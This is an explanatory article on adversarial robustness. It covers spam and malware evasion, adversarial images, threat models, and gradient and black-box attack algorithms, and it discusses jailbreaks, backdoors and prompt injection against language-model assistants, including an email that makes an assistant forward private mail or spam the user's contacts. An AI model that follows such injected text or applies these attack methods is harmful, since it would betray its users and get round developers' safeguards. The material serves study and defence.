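# Adversarial robustness: machine learning systems facing optimizers that seek chosen outputs

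## What is an adversarial attack on a machine learning system?

An adversarial attack is a search for an input that makes a trained machine learning system produce an output the attacker wants. A spammer who rewords an advertisement until it gets through a mail filter is carrying out an adversarial attack, and so is a user who rephrases a question until a chatbot gives an answer its developer meant it to withhold. The input the attack finds is called an adversarial example, and it is usually an altered version of an ordinary input. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a system keeps giving correct outputs under attack.

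### Models, losses and gradients

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, which researchers call parameters or weights. A very simple spam filter has one weight for each word in its vocabulary. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and marks the message as spam if the total is above zero. Suppose "free" has a weight of 2.0, "winner" 1.5 and "meeting" −1.2. A message containing "free" and "winner" then scores 3.5 and goes to the spam folder. A training procedure finds these weights using thousands of messages that people have labelled as spam or legitimate.

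The procedure measures how wrong the filter is with a number called the loss, which is close to zero when the model confidently gives the right answer and grows as the model gets further from it. For a spam message with score $s$, a common choice is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, which is about 0.03 at a score of 3.5 and about 0.74 at a score of −0.1, where the filter wrongly passes the message. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training computes the gradient, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. Neural networks, which arrange millions or billions of weights in layers, learn in the same way.

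An attacker can instead hold the weights fixed and vary the input. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input shows which changes to a message would raise the loss fastest. In the simple filter these changes are easy to see, because the most useful words to add are those with the most negative weights. Adding three words with the same weight as "meeting" lowers the score from 3.5 to −0.1, and the filter lets the spam through. The weights of a deep network interact in too many ways for anyone to find the best changes by eye, but the algorithm that trains the network can also compute this gradient quickly. An attacker without access to the weights must search using only the model's outputs.

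### Errors met by chance and errors found by search

Developers normally test a model on labelled examples that they kept out of training, and count how many it gets right. The result describes average-case performance. If $x$ is an input from the usual source, $y$ its correct label and $f$ the model, average-case accuracy is the probability

$$P\big[f(x)=y\big].$$

Worst-case accuracy sets a harder condition. Let $S(x)$ stand for all the changed versions of $x$ that an attacker could use instead. The model gets credit for $x$ only if it is right on every one of them:

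$$P\big[f(x')=y \ \text{ for every } x' \in S(x)\big].$$

What belongs in $S(x)$ depends on the threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Whatever the choice, a model can score well on the first quantity and still score badly on the second, because an error on one variant in a million barely changes an average but is enough for the attacker.

Small changes found by optimization can cause far more errors than larger random ones. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured this difference on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1. For one network, optimized changes with a typical size of 0.065 per pixel produced a wrong answer on every image. Random noise of size 0.1 gave the same network an error rate of 0%, and noise of size 0.3 gave 4.3%. Even with noise of size 1, which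 left the digits hardly readable to a person, accuracy was 51%. An engineer who tested such a network by adding noise would have called it stable. Szegedy and colleagues describe the harmful inputs as lying in low-probability "pockets", which random sampling around an image rarely hits but optimization finds easily.

Text filters showed the same thing. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, trained two kinds of filter on messages that Hotmail users had labelled, then worked out how many extra words a spammer would need. Adding random dictionary words made a message score as more spam-like, because real spammers had already been padding their mail with random words. An attacker who could send test messages and learn which ones the filter blocked needed only 30 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam through.

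### From spam filters to language models

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the first work on adversarial machine learning to 2004. That work dealt with spam, where the attackers were real and had money at stake. Many accounts of the subject begin with image recognition in 2013 or 2014, which Biggio and Roli consider about ten years too late.

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, who is penalized for each change to a message and rewarded whenever a spam message gets past. The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. A standard filter missed 94 of the spam messages when the adversary left them unchanged. When the adversary could add up to 20 words to each message, choosing those with the greatest effect on the filter's score, the filter missed all 481.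 Modifying the filter to account for this attack reduced the number missed to 93.

That recovery is less reassuring than it looks, because the adversary in the experiment was still targeting the old filter. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest over many rounds, with the two sides taking turns, and with word-adding attacks it never reached a stable state. Words that disguised spam in one round stopped working once the filter learned from the new spam. The adversary then dropped them, they became signs of legitimate mail again, and the cycle restarted. Actual spammers were more inventive than the simulated adversary. Biggio and Roli recount that in 2005 spammers began putting their text inside images, where a word filter could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, and spammers then blurred the images with noise.

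The early spam filters were linear, meaning that they added up weights as in the example above. Work from 2013 weakened the reasonable hope that more complicated models would hold up better. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, posted online in 2017) treats evasion as an optimization problem that applies to any classifier with a usable gradient. The attacker makes the detector's "malicious" score as low as possible while staying within a fixed distance of the original file. The main test was the detection of malicious PDF documents, where an attacker can add content but cannot safely remove any, so the search was limited to additions. A later review, *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), reports that fewer than ten inserted keywords were enough to evade a linear detector, and that this work was the first to show that non-linear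 malware detectors could fail too, contrary to an earlier finding.

In the same year, Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" in their work on images. They took photographs that AlexNet, a well-known image network of the time, classified correctly, and computed changes that a person could hardly see. AlexNet labelled every altered picture in their published sample "ostrich". The researchers had chosen that label in advance, so they controlled which mistake the network made.

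Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then showed that the search could take very little computation, since a single step based on the gradient was enough. For a simple model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, this step raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99% on images that people could still read. They also changed how GoogLeNet, a much larger network, classified an image by adjusting each pixel by about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. They compared such classifiers to a Potemkin village, because they work well on naturally occurring data but fail on inputs outside it. The problem is not limited to these older networks, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still studies pairs of nearly identical images.

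Language models made the problem familiar to the general public. Developers train most commercial language models to refuse certain requests, such as help with making weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. A user may find one just by trying different wordings. The model's answer may be accurate and well written, unlike the answer "ostrich", and the failure is that the model gave it at all.

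In prompt injection, a third party plants text in material that the model will process, such as a web page, an email or a document, to redirect what the model does. Some job applicants have hidden white-on-white text in their résumés so that an automated screener rates them highly, and in 2025 researchers found academic papers with concealed instructions meant for AI reviewers. The victim is the model's user, who has done nothing wrong and may never learn of the attack. The attack works because a language model receives its instructions and the material to be processed as one stream of text, with no dependable boundary between them. The term dates from 2022 and at first also covered users who overrode a developer's instructions. The programmer Simon Willison, who popularised it, has since insisted on keeping it separate from jailbreaking. The distinction matters because the injected instruction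 may be for an action that is harmless in itself, such as forwarding a file, which refusal training would not catch.

### A broader definition

For most of the decade after 2013, researchers mainly studied attacks in which someone changes a correctly classified image by an amount too small to notice and obtains a wrong label. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) proposed the much wider aim of "making AI systems robust to powerful optimizers that aim to induce specific system responses". An optimizer here is anything that searches for a way to induce those responses, whether a person, an algorithm, another AI system, or a training process that seeks high scores from a learned judge.

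The definition leaves out two conditions of the image work. The first is that the change must be small. Hendrycks and Mazeika see no reason to assume that an optimizer will keep to small distortions of a known type, since its attacks "could be unforeseen and even perceptible". Existing applications gave good grounds for this view. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* that malware does not have to resemble any particular harmless program. The attack works if the detector passes the malware. Similarly, someone who wants to get a copyrighted picture past an automatic checker can rotate it or distort it in a way the checker's designers never considered.

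Hendrycks and Mazeika also do not require the change to be imperceptible to a person. That requirement has little point unless a person is there to look. Mail filters and malware scanners handle far more items than anyone could inspect, and an attacker has no need to make a file look normal if no one will open it.

In one respect this goes back to where the field started. Dalvi's spammer could add a limited number of words but did not have to hide them, and padded spam often looked absurd to anyone who read it. Invisibility came to seem essential only with the later work on images.

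Limiting the attacker to small changes did serve a purpose, though, because it let researchers count errors automatically. If two photographs look identical, the correct label for one is the correct label for the other. Once the attacker may change anything, somebody has to decide whether the original answer is still correct. If an attacker repaints a picture of a panda as a bear, a classifier that answers "bear" has made no error. For malware, somebody has to check whether the file still does its damage. For a jailbreak, somebody has to judge whether the answer contains what the developer wanted withheld, and people can disagree about that. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues grant that work on simplified problems helps to drive progress, but they argue that the field had relied too heavily on this one simplification. The evidence from spam, malware and now language models seems to support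 them.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on training

The definition concerns a trained model and an attacker who controls its inputs. An attacker may instead corrupt the training data or edit the weights. Biggio and Roli call the input attack "evasion" and the corruption of training data "poisoning". Poisoning can leave a backdoor, or trojan, so that the model behaves normally until a secret trigger appears. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues give the example of an adversary teaching a door's face-recognition system to admit anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery.

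Adversarial inputs and backdoors can look alike from the outside, since in both cases an odd input produces a bad output, but the weakness comes from a different source. The weakness that made AlexNet label altered pictures as ostriches arose from ordinary training on ordinary photographs, and the attackers only had to find it. An attacker needs access at an earlier stage to plant a backdoor, and a defender can look for one by checking where the data came from or by examining the model for hidden triggers. Neither check would have helped AlexNet. The distinction is less clear for systems that keep learning while in use. A spammer who words a message to get past today's filter is attacking its input, whereas one who sends thousands of messages to change what the filter learns is poisoning it. Dalvi and colleagues considered only input attacks, assuming that the adversary could rewrite new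 messages but could not influence the ones that trained the filter.

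## What does a threat model have to specify?

A complete threat model states what the attacker can change, what it can observe and what resources it has. Dalvi and colleagues specified part of this when they let their simulated spammer rewrite new messages but kept it away from the training data. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence itself. Without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or too easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could edit the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues also hold attackers to the stated terms. If the designers of a defence claim that it withstands changes up to a certain size on one measure of distance, a researcher who fools it with changes that are small on a different measure has learned something useful about the defence but has not broken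 it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition of an official vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Anyone testing a defence also has to specify what resources the attacker has and whether the attacker or the defender moves first.

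### The attacker's goal

In an untargeted attack, any error will do. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular output, as when Szegedy and colleagues made AlexNet answer "ostrich". In the notation of the previous section, where researchers call $S(x)$ the perturbation set, an untargeted attack succeeds if

$$f(x') \neq y \ \text{ for some } x' \in S(x),$$

and a targeted attack with chosen output $t$ succeeds if

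$$f(x') = t \ \text{ for some } x' \in S(x).$$

If the target output $t$ is wrong, every targeted success is also an untargeted success, so untargeted attacks are easier. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses this fact to check published results. When a defence appears to do better against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones, the evaluation has probably missed some attacks.

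The usual score for a defence is its robust accuracy, which is the worst-case accuracy of the previous section written as an average over test inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, so a single misclassified variant in $S(x)$ brings the minimum down to 0. Suppose a model labels nine out of ten test images correctly, and an attacker then finds a misclassified variant for five of those nine. The model's robust accuracy is at most 40%, and it could be lower because the attacker may have missed misclassified variants of the other four images. Gilmer and colleagues point out that most published figures overestimate robust accuracy in this way, and that computing the exact value is in general intractable.

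Another score sets no fixed limit on the change. For each test input, the evaluator looks for the nearest input that the model gets wrong. The score is the average of those distances. Carlini and colleagues list both scores as common choices.

Some goals have nothing to do with wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker wants. Attacks on availability slow a system down or make it useless to others, attacks on integrity make it produce the attacker's output, and attacks on privacy extract training data or other confidential material. For generative models, which write text or make images, they add misuse, where the attacker wants to get around the owner's restrictions on outputs, as in a jailbreak. A prompt injection can serve several of these goals, because a planted instruction may tell an assistant to leak a document or to stop working.

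### What the attacker may change

Gilmer and colleagues describe five sets of rules for the attacker, which differ in whether the attacker chooses the starting input and in what must remain true of the finished one. Under the strictest rules, the attacker receives a random input and may make only changes that a person cannot detect. Under content-preserving rules, the attacker still has to start from a given input but may alter it visibly, as long as the content is preserved. For example, a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright checker can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will tolerate the changes to see the fight.

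The other three sets of rules let the attacker make the input from scratch. Under one, the input only has to look unsuspicious, as when people banned from a building disguise their faces to get past a camera while guards look on. Under another, it must carry a payload, as a spam message must carry its advertisement and malware must still do its damage. The third puts no constraints on the input, as when a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone by its face recognition can hold anything in front of the camera.

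In these three cases, the attacker need not start from an original $x$ from which to measure a distance. The perturbation set is then the same for every test input. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of an image that a spammer composed entirely to defeat filters, with no starting picture to compare it to.

A threat model must also specify which part of the input the attacker controls. A chatbot user, who types the whole question, has what Vassilev and colleagues call query access. They use the term resource control for an attacker who can alter material the model will read later, for example by planting text on a web page, but who may not be able to query the model directly.

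### Knowledge, access and feedback

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, a study of attacks on language-model defences, set out three levels of access.

- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights, can watch its internal calculations and can compute gradients.
- With black-box access including scores, the attacker can send any input and see how strongly the model favours each possible answer. For a language model these are scores for each possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one.
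- With black-box access to final outputs only, the attacker sees the label or the finished text and nothing else.

The spam filter from the previous section shows how much seeing the scores helps an attacker. A message containing "free" and "winner" scores 3.5, and adding the word "meeting" lowers the score to 2.3. A spammer who sees the scores knows at once that the word helped, but one who sees only the verdict gets "spam" both times and would have to add three such words before the verdict changed.

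An attacker may know a model's architecture but not its weights, or have the weights but not the training data. Vassilev and colleagues call these intermediate cases gray-box.

An attacker can know how a defence works without having access to the model's weights. Security practice assumes that the attacker knows the design, even if he can only send inputs and read answers. This rule is called Kerckhoffs' principle, after the cryptographer who stated it in 1883. A design is hard to keep secret, because many people work on it and outsiders can learn about it by experiment, and it is hard to replace once it is known. Cryptographers therefore publish their algorithms and hide only the key, which is easy to change. Carlini and colleagues apply the same standard to machine learning. A defender may keep a secret if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system. Random numbers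 drawn afresh for each input meet both conditions. A fixed list of numbers added to every output does not, because an attacker who knows what the output should have been can find the list by subtraction.

Developers of commercial systems do not always follow this practice. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that companies increasingly rely on layered defences whose details they keep private. They accept that this has protected users from harmful content, but object that it stops outsiders from testing the defences properly. Secrecy can make attacks harder for a while, but it gives no reason to trust the defences once their details come out.

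Gilmer and colleagues think it may be unrealistic to give every attacker full knowledge of the model and its training data. A social media site might ban someone the first time he uploads a prohibited picture, which leaves him very few chances to learn. This is compatible with Kerckhoffs' principle as long as the threat model limits the attacker's queries and does not assume he doesn't know the method.

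### Budget and the order of moves

The formula for robust accuracy takes the minimum over everything in $S(x)$, however long the worst case would take to find. Any actual test has a limited budget, which can heavily affect the result. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a large amount of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much harder it makes an attack. They accept that security can rest on how much computation an attack needs, as in cryptography, where breaking a cipher would take more computing than anyone has, but a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours offers no comparable security.

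For some applications, it is still right to assume that the attacker has a modest budget. Companies knowingly deploy malware detectors that a determined attacker could fool, either where attackers have little to gain or to sort files for human analysts. In such cases, the threat model should state the limit as a number of queries, an amount of money or a period of time, so that others can check whether it is realistic.

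The order of moves can matter even more. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, that method produces inputs with a fixed statistical pattern, and the defender can collect samples and train a new model on them. Dalvi's modified filter had this advantage. If the defender moves first, the attacker can study the finished defence and look for inputs it misses. According to Gilmer and colleagues, confusion on this point caused a cycle of failed work on detectors of adversarial examples. Several detectors recognised the output of existing attacks, but other researchers then broke them by adapting the attack to the detector.

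Spam filtering is a repeated game, so a filter that fails on Monday can be useful again on Tuesday. Other systems can't recover as easily. If a language model gives someone instructions for a weapon, correcting the model the next day does not take the instructions back. A threat model for such a system has to specify that the defender moves first and count every attack that succeeds after that.

### Why image research settled on small changes

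Most work on images after 2013 used one family of perturbation sets. Write $\delta = x' - x$ for the change to each number in the image. An Lp-bounded attack must keep the size of $\delta$ under a limit $\epsilon$:

$$S(x)=\{x' : \lVert x'-x\rVert_p \le \epsilon\}.$$

The choice of $p$ determines how to measure the size of a change. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any number. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_0$ measure counts how many numbers have changed, regardless of the amount.

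This choice let researchers count errors automatically and, because everyone had the same target, compare defences by a single number. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had meant it as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped that a solution would carry over to harder ones. By 2018 Gilmer and colleagues could count well over fifty defence papers that followed these rules, many of which cited security as their motive.

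Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep their changes undetectable, and found no convincing case. A common example in the literature was a subtly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. Someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Another example was a forged cheque that a bank's software reads as a larger sum. The bank would reverse that transaction as soon as a teller looked at the image.

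They also doubted that the norms measure what people see. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet for most images it is a large change under any $L_p$ norm. Two altered pictures can be equally far from the original in $L_2$ distance even though one looks untouched and the other is obviously spoiled.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which had withstood many attacks within its $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3. When they altered only the background pixels, the defended model misclassified every image. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle was also effective. This attack needed no access to the weights or the training data, and it took a median of six queries to cause an error.

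An attacker might not need to alter an input. Any model that makes errors will fail on some ordinary inputs, and an attacker who can try several can wait for one that fails. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed made this easier because they caused more errors on ordinary images than undefended models made. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, dissented on how to weigh these added errors. He thought the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that the right balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a model trained for robustness was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers who followed the assumed rules were present at least 7.1% of the time.

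Carlini and colleagues, including Goodfellow, replied the following year. They agreed that the Lp rules do not match real threats, but argued that a model which fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules. This reasoning is sound whenever the realistic attacker can do everything the limited one can. If $S_{\text{small}}(x)$ lies inside $S_{\text{real}}(x)$, the minimum over the larger set can never be higher, so robust accuracy against the real attacker is at most what it is against the limited one. That condition may not hold for an attacker using paint, who cannot set each pixel in a car's camera separately. Robustness over the smaller set also does not imply robustness over the larger one, as the digit experiment showed. The Lp rules are therefore useful for exposing weak models, but by themselves they provide very little evidence that a deployed system is secure.

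### Why language models are harder to pin down

Rando and colleagues argue that the move to language models has made the problem harder to define. In their account, researchers needed a limit for images because the correct label depends on what the image shows, and an attacker could otherwise change that, as in the case of the panda repainted as a bear. With a jailbreak, the developer wants certain outputs, such as a working recipe for a nerve agent, never to appear, whatever the user types. The attacker therefore has no starting text to respect, and researchers have nothing from which to derive a limit.

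The effect on the mathematics is considerable. Let $X$ be the set of all possible texts, and let $H(z)$ equal 1 if output $z$ is harmful. A jailbreak exists if

$$H(f(x'))=1 \ \text{ for some } x' \in X.$$

There is no longer an original input or a label, so researchers have no average over test inputs to report, only one yes-or-no fact about the whole model. To get a percentage, they write a list of forbidden requests and count how many an attacker gets the model to answer. This attack success rate depends on who wrote the list as well as on the model.

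The function $H$ is the other difficulty, because nobody has a formal definition of "harmful". Early studies searched the output for set phrases. Later ones used another language model as the judge, and many of these judges counted any answer other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when it contained nothing dangerous. People without expert knowledge struggle too, since they cannot tell whether instructions for a bomb would work. It is also unclear which successes should count. If a user pastes in a dangerous text and asks the model to repeat it, the output is harmful but the user has learned nothing. Splitting a dangerous question into several innocent ones may teach the user a great deal, even though nobody would call any of the outputs harmful.

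Some researchers think the task is simpler for language models than for image classifiers. An image classifier has to call guacamole "guacamole" and must never give that answer for a cat, whereas a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context. Rando and colleagues answer that the same knowledge can take so many forms that it is hard to define what a model must avoid, or to check that it always does. Another objection is that the field has finally taken on the real problem, and that researchers could still invent toy versions, for example by allowing the attacker only a prefix of fixed length. Rando and colleagues largely accept this. They consider it worthwhile to demonstrate attacks on loosely defined problems when the potential harm is plain, and recommend narrow, formal problems for research aimed at scientific understanding. Their broader claim that the field is making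 no progress depends on how well researchers test defences.

Some goals are harder to define precisely than others. A developer can write down exactly what it means for a model to reveal a particular password, but nobody can do the same for "dangerous advice".

### Two threat models written out

In the first case, an image classifier's attacker may change each pixel by at most 8/255, a common limit in the research literature. In the second, an assistant reads its user's email and can send messages, and the attacker is a stranger who writes to the user.

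| Entry | Image classifier | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | A chosen action, such as forwarding a private message to the stranger |
| Starting point | A random test image | None; the stranger writes the message |
| Allowed changes | At most 8 steps out of 255 in each colour value | Any text that the mail system will deliver |
| Knowledge | Everything, including the weights | The design, but not the user's request or other mail |
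| Access and feedback | White-box, with gradients | Final outputs at most, perhaps from the stranger's own account |
| Budget | A stated number of search steps | Unknown; the number of messages before someone blocks him |
| Order of moves | Defender first | Defender first, then repeated changes by both sides |

The table's entries for the classifier are exact. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker can raise or lower each value by up to 8, so each has at most 17 possibilities. A small image of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each has 3,072 numbers, so the perturbation set contains up to $17^{3072}$ images, or about $10^{3780}$. That is too many to list, but a program can check whether a given image belongs to the set by subtracting the original. It can also check whether the attack succeeded by comparing two labels. The table does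 not show that anyone would want to attack under these rules.

For the email assistant, by contrast, the attacker is easy to imagine. One technique in the 2025 NIST taxonomy, according to SC Media's *NIST releases new AI attack taxonomy with expanded GenAI section*, is an email containing instructions for the model to send malicious messages to everyone in the user's contact list, so that the attack spreads by itself.

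Part of this case can be written precisely. Let $u$ be the user's request, $c$ the developer's instructions together with the rest of the mailbox, and $m$ the stranger's message. He controls only $m$. If $a$ is the action he wants, his attack succeeds when $f(u,c,m)$ includes $a$, and the assistant's log will show whether it did. Since he does not know $u$ or $c$, he needs a message that works across many of them, which means looking for an $m$ that makes

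$$P_{u,c}\big[\,a \in f(u,c,m)\,\big]$$

as large as possible. Rando and colleagues agree that the goal of a prompt injection is often clear in this way. Researchers have built simulated environments that measure success exactly, although each new task is costly to add.

The set of allowed messages is harder to specify. An evaluator could cap the length at a thousand characters, but the cap would be arbitrary and would still leave more messages than anyone could search. If the user reads the mail before the assistant does, the message also has to look innocent, and no formula defines what looks innocent to a reader. It is also uncertain how much feedback the stranger would get. He might learn only that a forwarded message has reached him, or he might open an account with the same service and test messages there.

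Even the goal is hard to specify outside flagrant cases. People often make requests by email, and a user may tell the assistant to do whatever a colleague has asked. Forwarding an agenda is then right if the colleague wrote the message and wrong if an impostor did, even though the text may be identical. An evaluator can avoid the problem by testing only actions that no user would have wanted, such as mailing out passwords, but the developer of a real assistant also has to decide the doubtful cases.

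An assistant can also do damage without an outsider's involvement. NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, a call for comments due by March 2026, lists three separate risks: hostile data such as injected prompts, models tampered with during training, and models that take harmful actions without adversarial input. The table above covers only hostile data.

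## How does an attacker find an input that works, and why is there one to find?

A threat model defines which inputs an attacker may use, but the attacker still has to find one that works, and there are too many to try them all. An attacker who can see the target model's weights can often find one with a few gradient calculations. A very simple model shows why.

### How small changes add up

Take a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs as the early spam filters did:

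$$s = w\cdot x = w_1x_1+w_2x_2+\dots+w_nx_n.$$

Suppose every weight is either +0.1 or −0.1, and the attacker may move each input by at most 0.01. Moving one input by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by 0.001. Moving 10 inputs this way raises it by 0.01. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, and moving all of them raises the score by about 150.

Random noise of the same size does very little. If each input moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical shift grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. For the large image, the typical shift is $0.001\times\sqrt{150{,}528}$, or about 0.4.

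Scores also vary more from image to image when a model has more inputs, so the attacker's shift has to be compared with that variation. If pixel values were independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the scores of the large images would have a standard deviation of about 11, and the attacker's shift would be 13 times that. With 10 inputs, the shift would be only about a tenth of the standard deviation. These ratios don't depend on the size of the weights, because doubling every weight doubles both the shift and the standard deviation. In real photographs, neighbouring pixels resemble each other, so the scores can vary more widely.

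Goodfellow and colleagues gave the general rule. If the attacker may move each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$, and the average size of a weight is $m$, the score can change by $\epsilon mn$. Their fast gradient sign method applies the same idea to a deep network. Such a network has no single weight for each pixel, but the gradient of the loss gives a slope for each pixel at the image in question. The attacker keeps only the sign of each slope and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

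$$x' = x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

Here $L(x,y)$ is the loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$, and $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the image. For a two-class linear model, this change is exactly the worst one the limit allows. For a deep network it is an approximation that would be exact only if the gradient stayed the same along the whole step.

The approximation was good enough for the attack to succeed on most images. On handwritten digits with a limit of 0.25, a small deep network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether training on images with random noise added to every pixel would protect networks, but the error rate under attack was still 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another. Random noise almost never lines up with the gradient,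 so training on it does little to protect a network against changes that do.

### Projected gradient descent

A deep network's gradient changes as the image changes, so one long step can overshoot or head in a direction that soon stops helping. Projected gradient descent takes many short steps and recalculates the gradient at each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the standard attack on image classifiers. When each pixel value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the attack works as follows.

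1. Choose a random starting image within the limit around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every pixel value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Wherever a value is now more than $\epsilon$ from the original, set it back to the limit. Do the same for values outside the range of possible colours.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then start again from another random image and keep the most harmful result.

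Step 4 is the projection, which the formula writes as $\Pi_{S(x)}$. If $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ steps, the next image is

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(k)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Suppose each pixel value can change by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, and each move changes it by 2. A value that was originally 100 and has reached 107 would move to 109, but the projection returns it to 108. If the slope for that pixel later changes sign, the next move lowers the value to 106.

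This version is untargeted. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the wanted label $t$ in place of $y$ and reverses the sign, so that each step makes the model more confident in $t$:

$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_{S(x)}\Big(x^{(k)}-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},t)\big)\Big).$$

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) credits Kurakin and colleagues with extending the one-step method to repeated steps and chosen labels in 2016.

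This search is not guaranteed to find the worst allowed image. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The searches ended at images far apart from one another, but their final losses were nearly equal, with no extreme outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They could not rule out a few isolated images with a far higher loss, so a defense that withstands this search has passed a good test but may still fail against another attack.

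### Searching without gradients

An attacker who can only send inputs and see scores can estimate the gradient. The obvious way is to change one pixel value at a time and record how the score changes. At two queries per value, one gradient for the 224 by 224 image would take 301,056 queries. *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent* (2020) notes that an early attack of this kind had a high success rate but needed a huge number of queries.

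*Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) reduced the cost by changing all the pixels at once in random directions. *Output Randomization* (2021) writes out the estimate:

$$g=\frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

Each $u_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for each pixel value, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the trial change. The attacker tries each direction forwards and backwards, then weights it by the difference between the two results. For the linear model above, the bracket divided by $2\sigma$ is exactly $w\cdot u_i$, and the average of $(w\cdot u_i)u_i$ over many random directions is $w$. The attacker uses $g$ in place of the true gradient in projected gradient descent.

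The estimate can be very poor and still be useful. Using 50 random directions, which takes 100 queries, it has the correct sign for only about 50.7% of the weights in the 150,528-input example. But a step of 0.01 based on those signs shifts the score by about 2, roughly five times as much as random noise does. The attacker can accumulate small gains by repeating the estimate with new directions.

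Other searches never estimate a gradient. An evolution strategy makes a set of random variants, keeps those that score best and produces new variants from them. *Black-box adversarial attacks using Evolution Strategies* (Qiu, Custode and Iacca, 2021) compared three such algorithms on image classifiers. All three usually fooled the networks easily, and they differed in success and number of queries mainly on harder tasks. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) describes the extreme case, in which the attacker learns only the predicted label. The attacker can then start from an image that already gets the wanted label and move it gradually towards the original, checking that the label stays the same.

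The attacker can also train a substitute model, for example on inputs that the target has labelled, run a gradient attack on the substitute and send the result to the target. Such attacks often transfer between models, even when they have different designs and learned from separate data. Goodfellow and colleagues found that combining models gave little protection. Their average of twelve networks misclassified 91.1% of the altered digits when they computed the attack against the whole group, and 87.9% when they computed it against only one of the twelve.

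Transfer suits an attacker who cannot risk many failed attempts. But the substitute may differ from the target in a way that makes the input fail, and the attacker will not know until they try it on the target.

### Text and the common search loop

Gradient attacks depend on small changes to the input, which text does not allow. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but cannot move a word 1% of the way from "cat" to "dog". A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker with the weights can compute a gradient for those numbers. However, following the gradient may lead to a point that does not correspond to any token. Replacing that point with a nearby real token can lose the benefit, and even a small change of wording can alter the model's answer unpredictably.

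Attackers therefore use the gradient mainly to suggest replacements, which they then test. According to Nasr and colleagues, one widely used attack of this kind makes 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 in total, to find a string of 20 tokens. They consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend searching over the text directly.

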